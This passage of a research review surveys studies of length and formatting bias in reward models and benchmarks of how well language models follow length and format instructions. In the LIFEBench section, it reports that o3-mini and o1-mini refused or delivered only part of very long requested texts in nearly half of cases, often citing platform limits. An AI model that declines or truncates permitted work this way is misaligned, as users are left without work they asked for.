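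Repeating the cycle made the effect stronger. When the model wrote fresh answers after each round of training, one round on 20,000 requests produced about as much formatting as a single pass over all 60,000, and later rounds added more. Each round starts from answers that are already more formatted, and adding bold text raises the score more easily than improving the content does. This is the most complete public demonstration of how choices between answers shape a model's default style, although Zhang and colleagues introduced the bias deliberately and used small models.

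### Taking length bias out of a reward model

To reduce length bias, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, with mixed results. It worked very well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the standard version's 57% of the time. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, and on RLCD its scores still rose with length.

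Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead measure the bias and then train it away. Their method has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model on preference data and leave its length bias in place.
2. They train a second, much smaller network to predict the reward model's scores from the number of tokens alone. It never sees the text, so whatever it predicts correctly is the part of the score that follows length.
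3. They continue training the reward model with two goals, predicting people's choices and keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Every eight steps they switch to updating the small network, so that it keeps up with whatever length bias remains.

The small network can learn a curved relationship between length and score, while most earlier methods assumed that each extra token adds the same amount. Scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. Votes in the French arena showed a similar pattern, with a strong preference for length only among shorter answers. If other reward models behave this way, length bias is a better explanation for two-line replies growing to two paragraphs than for reports running to twelve pages.

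Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a reward model built from Qwen2.5 7B. Without the method, the model agreed with people 80.7% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 56.9% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With it, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy was almost unchanged at about 70%. A model trained with DPO on the corrected choices wrote 174 tokens on average instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Subtracting a fixed amount per token, the simplest alternative, only reduced the length to 227 tokens. Results with Gemma 2 9B were similar.

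Much the same method can reduce formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two scores, one that tracked the amount of bold text and lists and one that was independent of it. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on other tests. Deleting every pair that contained bold or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse.

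The objection to all this, which Zhao and colleagues raise themselves, is that readers often prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one, and some requests explicitly ask for length. A correlation of exactly zero between length and score is therefore the wrong target, because a reward model that meets it no longer reflects part of what people like.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced several biases in reward models but overcorrected for lists. They added training pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature, to teach the models not to reward that feature. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had matched people's preference for lists before the added training and fell short of it afterwards. Removing a bias safely requires knowing how much of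 the preference people share, which probably differs between chat replies and documents.

### How much comes from web text

Preference training may only strengthen a habit that models already have. According to Freeburg, they learn to structure text during pretraining, from the large amount of markdown on the web, and later training strengthens or weakens the habit. Developers who filter their pretraining data for well-organized writing also select a lot of software documentation and forum answers, most of it in markdown.

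Comparing a base model with its tuned version tests whether tuning creates the habit of using markdown. Freeburg did this with Llama 3.1 8B and found 28 markdown elements in ten samples from the base model, so the habit existed before tuning. Em dashes, which Freeburg regards as a trace of the same habit, fell from about 0.5 per 1,000 words to none after tuning. But this is evidence from one small model and ten samples, and Llama uses little markdown in essays anyway.

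Sun and colleagues' markdown-only classifier identified the right tuned model 77.7% of the time but the right base model only 38.5% of the time, not far above chance. Formatting differences between companies' models therefore seem to come mostly from later training. The result doesn't show how much markdown the base models used, because they could all have used a lot of it in the same way.

*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, found that base models could pick up list formatting from a few examples in the prompt, though they mixed bullets and sub-bullets inconsistently, a mistake tuned models largely avoided. Only the base models were given examples, so the comparison measures ability and doesn't show what either kind of model would do by default. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest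 overall to human writing, but the study compared broad features of style, not headings or lists.

None of these comparisons shows how much of the formatting comes from each stage of training. A tuned model has usually been through both fine-tuning on example answers and preference training, so a difference from the base model could come from either. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues isolates preference training and shows that it can add formatting, but it has no base model to compare with. A proper test would give the same requests to one model after each stage of training and count the headings, lists and bold text each time. To measure the effect of markdown in web text, someone would also have to pretrain a second model on the same data without it.

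## Tests of length: what models do by default and when given a target

If preference training rewards length, models trained this way should write more than a request needs. This is easiest to check with questions that need almost no answer, because any extra text stands out. Tests with a length instruction measure whether a model can produce the amount of text a user asks for. Models usually write too much when given no target, but most write far too little when asked for several thousand words.

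### Questions that need only a short answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench from 304 English prompts:

- 60 messages with too little content to act on, such as "42" or "fix this", where the ideal reply is a short request for clarification or a brief acknowledgment
- 126 factual questions with a short, fixed answer
- 118 requests for a single line of code, such as the command that counts the lines in a file

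For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it adds to that answer, ignoring markdown:

excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The shortest sufficient answer to a question asking for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities and pressure has 147 characters, so its excess is 146 characters. A model's overall figure is the average of three medians, one for each type of prompt, which keeps a few very long answers from dominating it.

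The ranking has 76 entries, and some models appear both with and without reasoning. The models had no system prompt, and the requests didn't mention length. The table shows the extra characters for a selection of entries.

| Model | Overall | Unclear message | Factual question | One line of code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
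| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the least excess text and GLM-4.5 the most. Models in the middle of the ranking wrote about 274 characters more than the request needed, or two or three sentences.

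Models differ in which kinds of prompts they answer with extra text. GPT-5 added almost nothing to a factual answer but added a short paragraph when replying to an unclear message, while GPT-4o was brief with unclear messages and long-winded about code. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the asterisk. When asked for one Git command, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command and then added an unrequested list of what the command displays, a sample of its output and several variations.

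Borisov and colleagues report that excess length rose slightly with release date, with a correlation of 0.21 among the 57 models whose dates they had. That accounts for about 4% of the variation and could easily be chance. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is more informative because OpenAI used preference training on that model too, so preference training doesn't have to produce long answers to simple questions.

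Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, halved the excess length for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Qwen Plus.

YapBench treats every extra character as waste, which is too strict for some of its questions. For example, a reader who expected the largest desert to be the Sahara will probably want a sentence explaining why it is Antarctica. The shortest sufficient answers also reflect one team's judgment, and nobody checked whether the models' answers were correct. The main limitation is that none of the prompts asks for a document. A model that answers "Jupiter" in one word may still pad a report, so the ranking measures default style in short exchanges and is only weak evidence about longer ones.

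### Extra words when the model is unsure

Some extra text may reflect a model's uncertainty rather than a bias toward length. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found that models used more words on questions where their uncertainty was higher, even when instructed to be brief.

The researchers gave 14 models questions from five datasets, most of them about long documents such as research papers, novels and film scripts. They kept only questions whose correct answer was at most three tokens long, told the models to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible", and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. For example, when asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large" instead of giving the number, 3,029.

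Every model gave verbose answers on every dataset. The average rate ranged from about 14% for Llama 3 70B to over half for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 29%. Verbose answers were also less accurate, scoring about 12 percentage points lower on average and lower in about nine out of ten combinations of model and dataset. This was despite a measure that favors longer replies, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply.

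Zhang, Das and Zhang measured uncertainty in three open models using perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the words it wrote. For one closed model, they measured how much several answers to the same question differed. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models, most sharply at around three tokens.

Their explanation is that when a model is confident, one informative token has a much higher probability than the rest, and the answer starts with it. When the model isn't confident, the probabilities are spread over many candidates, and a safe opening, such as repeating the question, can be the most likely. That opening can't end the sentence, so the model has to keep going. They based this explanation on individual examples, not systematic measurement.

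The study shows a correlation between uncertainty and extra words, but hard questions could cause both. Its threshold for verbosity is also very low. It counts the four-word answer "Pistacia has more species" as verbose, though few readers would find that too long. If the same pattern holds in documents, they should have the most padding where the model is most uncertain, but the study didn't test document-length answers.

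Length can still serve as a warning sign in short factual answers. Zhang, Das and Zhang had Mistral 7B answer first and passed the question to GPT-4o whenever its answer exceeded three tokens. With this method, 16% of the final answers were verbose, compared with 29% when GPT-4o answered everything.

### How LIFEBench scores a requested length

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow length instructions. It has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative or news writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries. Each task has ten length targets, which double from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). Each target is set as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum, for a total of 10,800 cases. The instructions state the length explicitly, for example "The summary must be equal to 128 words long."

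The benchmark has two measures. The first is length deviation, the error as a share of the requested length. Its average can mislead, because answers that are too long offset answers that are too short, and because one extreme case can swamp everything else. A 2,000-word answer to a 16-word request has a deviation of +12,400%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a length score from 0 to 100. For an exact target, the formulas are:

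length score = 100 × e^(5 × length deviation), if the text is too short

length score = 100 × e^(−2 × length deviation), if the text is long enough or too long

When the limit is a maximum, any text at or under it scores 100, and the second formula scores longer texts. When the limit is a minimum, any text at or over it scores 100, and the first formula scores shorter texts.

The multipliers, 5 for a shortfall and 2 for an excess, penalize a shortfall much more heavily. The table applies them to a request for exactly 1,500 words.

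| Words written | Length deviation | Length score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | −0.6 | 5 |
| 900 | −0.4 | 14 |
| 1,200 | −0.2 | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,800 | +0.2 | 67 |
| 2,250 | +0.5 | 37 |
| 2,400 | +0.6 | 30 |

A text that is 300 words too short gets the same score as one that is 750 words too long. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a user can delete extra text but has to write whatever is missing. That is reasonable for a first draft but much less so for condensing, where the user wanted the model to do the cutting. Someone who asks for a long report to be cut to 1,500 words and gets 2,400 still has 900 words to cut, yet the formula scores that result twice as high as a 900-word version.

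### Exact targets, ceilings and floors

When given exact length targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. A single text scores 60 if it is about 10% too short or 26% too long. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest with 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). GPT-4o scored 49.1.

Ceilings looked much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90, but much of that comes from the scoring. A model that wrote 500 words every time would get full marks for every ceiling from 512 words up, and models rarely had to shorten their answers to meet the higher ceilings. Low ceilings are a better test, and scores on them varied. At 16 words, GPT-4o scored 98 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53. Floors have the opposite weakness, because almost any answer clears a low one. Only six models averaged above 90 on floors, and 18 of the 26 scored below 40 when the floor was 8,192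 words.

The average for exact targets doesn't show whether texts were too long or too short, which changes with the length requested. This table gives the average deviation for English texts.

| Model | 64 words | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | +1% | +1% | +5% | +7% | +4% | −80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +4% | +50% | +37% | +17% | −17% |
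| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −5% | +1% | −13% | −23% | −36% | −48% |
| DeepSeek V3 | +9% | +7% | +17% | −18% | −54% | −80% |
| GPT-4o | +4% | +12% | −7% | −46% | −75% | −88% |

All five models fell short when asked for 8,192 words, but their results differed at the lengths that matter most for reports. Asked for 2,048 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 2,800 on average and GPT-4o about 1,100. Users who request 2,000 words could therefore be right to complain that AI writes too much or too little, depending on the model.

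GPT-4o's figures work out to about 1,100 words for a target of 2,048 and about 1,000 words for targets of 4,096 and 8,192, so raising the target above 2,048 did not make it write more. DeepSeek V3 also levelled off, at between 1,600 and 1,900 words, while Claude and Gemini kept writing more as the target rose.

Output limits explain only part of the shortfall. Several models, including DeepSeek V3, had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which is too few for 8,192 English words. But DeepSeek V3 usually stopped long before its limit, and GPT-4o's limit of 16,384 tokens was high enough for that many words.

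Refusals explain some of the remaining length errors. When asked for 8,192 words, o3-mini and o1-mini declined or delivered only part of the text with an apology in nearly half of cases, often citing platform limits. The average rate across all models was over 10%. Refusals were negligible at 1,024 words and below, so they don't explain errors in a two-page memo.

Reasoning models can draft an answer, count its words and revise it before replying. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this, but the method only partly helped with short targets and failed with long ones. Reasoning raised the average score for exact targets from 55 to 61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 52 to 58 for Qwen3 235B, but lowered it from 48 to 44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

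### Long inputs and summaries

Summaries had the lowest scores of the four task types for 19 of the 26 models. The source texts were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, so the low scores could come from the task itself or from the length of the prompt.

To test the effect of input length alone, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cut 16 of the long texts to three sizes (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000) and asked the models to continue each version at ten different target lengths. Scores for 21 of the 26 models fell as the input grew. The largest fall was 13.6 points, for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write long texts. The models whose scores fell markedly were also weak at summaries, which suggests that long input is at least part of the reason for that weakness.

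Long input helped a little with the longest targets, perhaps because the models had more material to use. Summaries followed the same pattern, with smaller losses than other tasks at long targets and their worst results at short ones, which are the targets that matter to someone condensing a document.

This result suggests that models may have trouble condensing text, but it isn't a reliable measure of the problem. The test used only 40 source texts, and some of the requests are strange, such as an 8,192-word "summary" of a 10,000-word text. The score also measures only length, so a bad summary can score as well as a good one of the same length.

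### Do models know how much they have written?

A model has no word counter, so one explanation for these errors is poor length awareness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on a subset of 60 tasks, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words. They told each model to end its answer with the number of words it had written, not the number requested, and compared that figure with a real count.

Most models wrote too much when the limit was short and too little when it was long. They underestimated their own length with short limits and overestimated it with long ones, and in both cases the length they reported was closer to the request than the actual length was. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini, which underestimated their length throughout, and GLM-4-9B, which repeated the requested number regardless of how much it had written.

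The pattern suggests that models miscount their words, since miscounting would explain both errors. A model that has written 1,400 words of a 2,000-word report but estimates 1,900 would stop too early. At short limits, an estimate that is too low would let the model run past the target. The models that reported their output length most accurately, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also followed length instructions better than most, although stronger models might do better at both for unrelated reasons.

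A second experiment tested how well models count words as they write by having them insert a marker after every 100 words. At short and moderate target lengths, most models kept the gaps close to 100 words. At longer targets, the gaps became erratic for some models, and those from Qwen2.5 7B ranged from 50 to 800 words. Models can apparently keep track of length better over a paragraph or two than over a whole document.

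A learned preference for answers of a certain length could also explain these results. A model with a habit of writing about 800 words would overshoot short limits and undershoot long ones without counting anything. If it then guessed a total between its actual length and the requested one, its reported lengths would look like those in the experiment. GLM-4-9B shows that a model can also report the requested length without estimating its own.

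The reported figures are evidence that miscounting isn't the whole problem. For most models, they were also above the short targets and below the long ones. If models missed the targets only because they miscounted, the reported figures would match the targets.

GPT-4o's plateau also suggests a habit rather than a counting error. Its answers stayed at around 1,000 words while the target rose from 2,048 to 8,192. A counting error would have had to grow with the target to produce that, so a ceiling on the model's usual length is a simpler explanation. Training can create such habits, as the models rewarded for length alone showed. LIFEBench also includes three models that their developers had trained to write long texts. Two of them, both called LongWriter, scored 26 and 34 on exact targets of 8,192 words, compared with 4 and 2 for the standard versions, but they did much worse than the standard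 versions at 16 words. The training seems to have raised their usual length even when the target was short.

Models may start falling short of long word targets before preference training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked four base models for 8,192 words, with examples in the prompt, and the models' averages ranged from about 570 to 1,090 words. The researchers suggest that pretraining data contains too few long texts, though the examples may also have influenced the length.

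They also found that, for targets up to 2,048 words, asking Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B for a longer text lowered the probability of the end mark, and the answers got longer. At the longest targets, this relationship no longer held in any of the four models they examined. A length instruction therefore affects when a model stops, but only within a certain range. Giving models an accurate count while they write would better show how much of the error comes from counting.

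### Results from 2026

LIFEBench tested only models from before mid-2025, and no one seems to have published a test of the leading models of late 2026 on its document-length targets. We therefore don't know how far a current model would miss a 1,500-word target, or in which direction.

Two papers reuse the benchmark in altered forms, so their results don't settle the question. *Length Value Model* (2026) states the targets in tokens instead of words and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. *LARFT* (2026) leaves out the targets above 4,000 words because the models it starts from can't produce that much text.

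The most recent results on newer models concern single sentences. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in June 2026 on 100 short questions, with instructions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 hit the exact number 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 62.7%. The average was 49.5% across eleven models, because the researchers excluded two Gemini models whose saved answers were suspiciously short. GPT-5.5 might do better in normal use, since the researchers had turned off its reasoning and it couldn't draft an answer and count the words first.

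The misses were small, averaging 0.7 words across all answers. When six of the models were given a range of 8 to 12 words, they stayed within it 89.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never missed. In these very short answers, models usually come close to the requested length but often don't match it exactly.

The wording of the instruction mattered a good deal. In a comparison of nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 54.9% of the time, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" worked 36.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 80.7% to 35.7%. The two sentences ask for the same thing, so a score from a single wording partly reflects how well that wording suits the model. LIFEBench used nearly the same wording throughout, so some of its models might have scored differently with another.

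## Tests of format instructions: several at once, over several turns, and after a correction

Most models in Freeburg's test obeyed a ban on markdown when it was the only format instruction in a single request. A request for a real document usually has more rules, which may include a length, a number of sections, a heading style and a tone, and the user may have given some of them several messages earlier.

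Researchers score requests that contain several instructions by follow rate and all-pass rate. The follow rate is the share of individual instructions that a model follows. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that follow every instruction, which is what most users need, and it falls much faster as instructions are added. If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it follows all ten in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its answers.

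### Stacking instructions

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, used 22 instructions that a program can check. These include a limit of 50 words, a minimum of 150 words, exactly five bullet points, all lowercase text, a section headed "Assumptions" and valid JSON (a data format that other programs can read). The researchers randomly drew stacks of 1 to 20 instructions, with 30 stacks of each size, and added each stack to ten questions asking for advice. The table shows the follow rates.

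| Instructions in the request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

The three models scored about the same with five instructions, but their scores differed widely with sixteen. The ranking also depends on the task. With 20 instructions on programming problems, GPT-5-mini (44%) scored about the same as Sonnet (45%) and higher than Gemini (34%).

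These figures exaggerate the problem, because nobody could follow all the instructions in the larger stacks. Of the 231 pairs of instructions, 15 are contradictory, such as the two word limits. Nine of the 15 involve JSON, which can't contain markdown headings or start with "Answer:". A model can avoid all 15 contradictions by dropping four instructions (JSON, lowercase, a code block around the whole answer, and one of the word limits), so the best possible score on a stack of 20 is about 80%. A model that writes JSON can break nine other instructions by doing so. In an example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote valid JSON and broke four of the others as a result.

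Some pairs of instructions also fail even though it is possible to follow both. Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points or included an "Assumptions" section when given either instruction alone. Given both, it never followed them in the same answer, although the assumptions could have been two of the five bullets. Sonnet had 26 such clashes among the 216 possible pairs. GPT-5-mini had only 23 despite its much larger fall, so clashes between pairs don't explain why it did worse.

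In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) ran a similar test without the contradictory combinations, using 15 models, 36 kinds of instruction and up to 12 instructions at a time. GPT-5.5 followed every instruction in at least half of its answers with up to six instructions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half by three instructions. With eight instructions, the models followed about 41% of them on average, and followed all eight in 5.7% of answers.

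Many of these instructions are puzzles that no ordinary request would contain, such as avoiding a given letter or writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count. Models followed only about 71% of them even when given one at a time, so the number of instructions at which models start to fail probably doesn't apply to everyday format instructions. Three models also often left out the tags marking the start and end of the answer, which makes their scores less reliable.

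Missing one instruction made a model hardly more likely to miss another, and an instruction's position in the list made almost no difference. Models therefore follow every instruction less often as the list grows, mostly because each added instruction is another chance to miss one, and because each one also becomes slightly harder to follow. Telling the models to plan before writing didn't help.

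### Rewriting the stack as an ordered list

Anand and Chattaraj also tested whether a better-organized prompt would help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each stack as a numbered checklist grouped by type, with format instructions last. It merged overlapping instructions, noted which to follow when two conflicted, and ended the checklist with a reminder to check every item.

In stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewritten prompt raised the follow rate by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet's own rate fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, the change was +4.0 points for GPT-5.5, −2.0 for Claude Opus and −1.0 for Gemini Pro. Even with the rewritten prompt, GPT-5-mini missed about two-thirds of the instructions in a stack of 20.

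The order of the instructions doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Sorting them by type without rewriting them changed the two weaker models' rates by about one point and lowered Sonnet's from 63% to 50%. The note about priorities may matter more, since so many of the stacks contained contradictions, but the researchers didn't test it separately. They also didn't compare the rewritten prompts with prompts written by a careful person, so the result mainly shows that a weak model does better with an organized list than with a random one.

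### Instructions for one part of a document

A user may want a table in one section and plain prose everywhere else. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request by giving 17 models a topic and an outline with separate instructions for individual sections. In one example, the history section of a document about ice hockey had to be in German, cover two given subjects and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs checked some instructions and an LLM judge checked the rest, including the required content. A second set of tasks had no outline, and every instruction applied to the whole document.

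| Model | Score with section instructions | Score with whole-document instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The scores are weighted follow rates, so 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of the documents were fully correct. Strong models followed section instructions well even when there were many. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 between the lightest and heaviest sets of short documents, while GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Adding instructions to other sections also made GPT-5 nano worse at the section being scored, but barely affected the strongest models.

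The low scores for whole-document instructions are harder to interpret. Goldstein and colleagues warn that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, and they didn't check each task for contradictions between different kinds of instruction. Contradictions are more likely when every instruction applies to the same text, which may partly explain why no model scored above 0.85 on these tasks. But contradictions can't be the whole reason, because Kimi K3 scored 0.19 higher than Claude Fable 5 on the same tasks.

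Format instructions can also be nested. A report might need three headed sections, the first with two subsections, one of which must be a single sentence containing a particular term. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested seven models on 600 requests with up to three levels of nesting. (The "hierarchy" in the name refers to nesting, not to whose instructions take priority.) The table shows all-pass rates for the three best models.

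| Model | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 49% | 43% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 42% | 28% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 38% | 14% | 6% |

The other four models started between 49% and 63% and ended at 4% or below. Mao and Chen attribute the decline to nesting, but the number of instructions also rose. The published averages are consistent only if the most deeply nested requests had roughly five to seven times as many instructions as requests with no nesting. GPT-5.5 followed 60% of individual instructions at one level of nesting and 67% at three, so its later decline comes from having more instructions to follow, not from each one getting harder.

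The scoring partly explains the drop at the first level. If a required section is missing or the program can't find it, every instruction inside that section counts as failed too. Gemini 3 Flash usually failed this way, while the four weaker models mostly got the structure right but missed scattered details.

Exact counts were the hardest instructions to follow. The seven models together met exact character counts 54% of the time and exact word counts 67% of the time. GPT-5.5 met word counts 97% of the time with its reasoning set to high. In the single-sentence tests by Zhan and colleagues, it met them 63% of the time without reasoning. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that reasoning helps a great deal with counting.

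### Instructions that conflict

When two instructions conflict, the model has to choose, and developers generally want the system prompt to take priority over the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests this with 41 pairs of opposing instructions about formatting, language, tone and wording. Each model faced four versions of every conflict:

- one instruction in the system prompt, with nothing opposing it
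- one instruction in the user's message, with no system prompt
- one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message
- both instructions in the user's message

The last version is a control. A model might write prose instead of bullet points because it tends to write prose, no matter who asks for it. Comparing the last two versions separates this tendency from the effect of the system prompt.

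Three of the eight models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the message. On a scale where 0 means the system prompt carries no extra weight, Gemma 4 31B scored +0.45, gpt-oss-20b +0.20 and a smaller Gemma 4 +0.19. Two Llama models (−0.29 and −0.26) and Qwen2.5 7B (−0.15) followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, and the other two models showed no clear effect. The models named here are all free to download, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial assistants.

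### Instructions from earlier in the conversation

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three format instructions. The first instruction came in the opening message and any others came later. The researchers kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 followed every instruction in at least one of eight attempts, so every task was possible.

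The average all-pass rate was 33% with one instruction, 21% with two and 13% with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 48% overall. These rates are low because the instructions were unusually demanding, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. In a separate set of tasks, the same models met about 91% of less rigid requirements, such as keeping to a persona.

Whether an instruction came in the first message or the last made no detectable difference to how often models followed it, and they did no worse in conversations of ten messages than in conversations of four. Reasoning helped more than model size. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22% to 38%, while going from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one without reasoning added about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened the average response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

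This doesn't disprove the forum complaint that GPT-4o's markdown came back after the first reply. Xu and colleagues had other models write all the earlier replies, and the model under test wrote only the last one, so it couldn't repeat a mistake of its own. Ten messages is also a fairly short conversation. Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, where accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

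Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models write and revise research proposals over six turns. Each of the 38 briefs included five to eight firm requirements. In one condition, the user kept pressing for improvements with messages such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the requirements in a separate copy of the conversation.

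The models restated the requirements almost perfectly and still departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of final proposals that stretched or broke at least one requirement ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B. A stricter judge put the range at 42% to 99%. Most of these cases stretched a requirement rather than breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 37% of the proposals written under pressure and 8% of those written in a single turn.

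The requirements concerned content, not format, but the proposals also grew, averaging 14.6 methodological elements under pressure compared with 9.7 in a single turn. One of the messages asked for another component, which accounts for some of that growth. The models added it without cutting anything to stay within the brief.

### Going against a default, and responding to a correction

*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's default style interferes with following format instructions. Ten models first answered 910 questions with no format instructions, and the researchers recorded which of 66 formatting features each answer contained. The models then answered 5,000 versions of the questions, each with three instructions to include or avoid certain features. A ban on bullet points, for example, goes against a model's default only if its first answer used them.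 Gao and colleagues call following an instruction that goes against the default "correction", although nobody tells the model that it made a mistake.

All-pass rates ranged from 52% for Qwen3.5 9B to 83% for Kimi K3, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 60%. The researchers had removed the easiest versions, so models should do better on ordinary requests. Models were also inconsistent about changing a default across versions of the same question. Even Kimi K3 made only 80% of the changes every time it was asked to, and Qwen3 235B made 55%.

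Qwen3.6 27B was only slightly less likely to follow an instruction that went against its default than one that matched it. Given one instruction at a time, it followed 87% of those that went against its default and 91% of those that matched it. Given all three together, it followed 84% and 87%. It followed all three 64% of the time, compared with the about 70% expected if combining them had not made them harder to follow.

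Qwen3.5 9B's all-pass rate rose from 53% to 65% when the prompt included a general reminder to identify every constraint, plan a minimal structure, leave out unrequested content and check the result. Vasileva found no benefit from planning alone, so the gain may have come from another part of the reminder, or differences in the models and tasks may explain the differing results.

Most studies of how models respond to correction after breaking an instruction use automatic feedback. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a system for answering clinical questions met all its requirements on the first try in 64% of the 470 test cases. A correction loop raised this to 100% within five attempts. Word count made up 95% of the errors. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) describes a similar loop for code, in which the model received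 a list of the requirements it had missed. The gains shrank after the third round.

A correction can also make the output worse. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes three recurring problems: the model spoils something that was right, repeats the original mistake, or fixes it and introduces a new one. An automatic loop that checks only word count would miss the first and third. None of these studies tests the most common case, in which a user just writes "I said no bullet points."

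### When a small ban makes the whole answer worse

A model can also follow a format instruction and give a much poorer answer as a result. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without a trivial restriction on wording or format. The eight restrictions included bans on commas, colons, bullet points and the word "the". The models usually obeyed, but their answers got shorter. With commas banned, one answer from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 685 tokens to 297.

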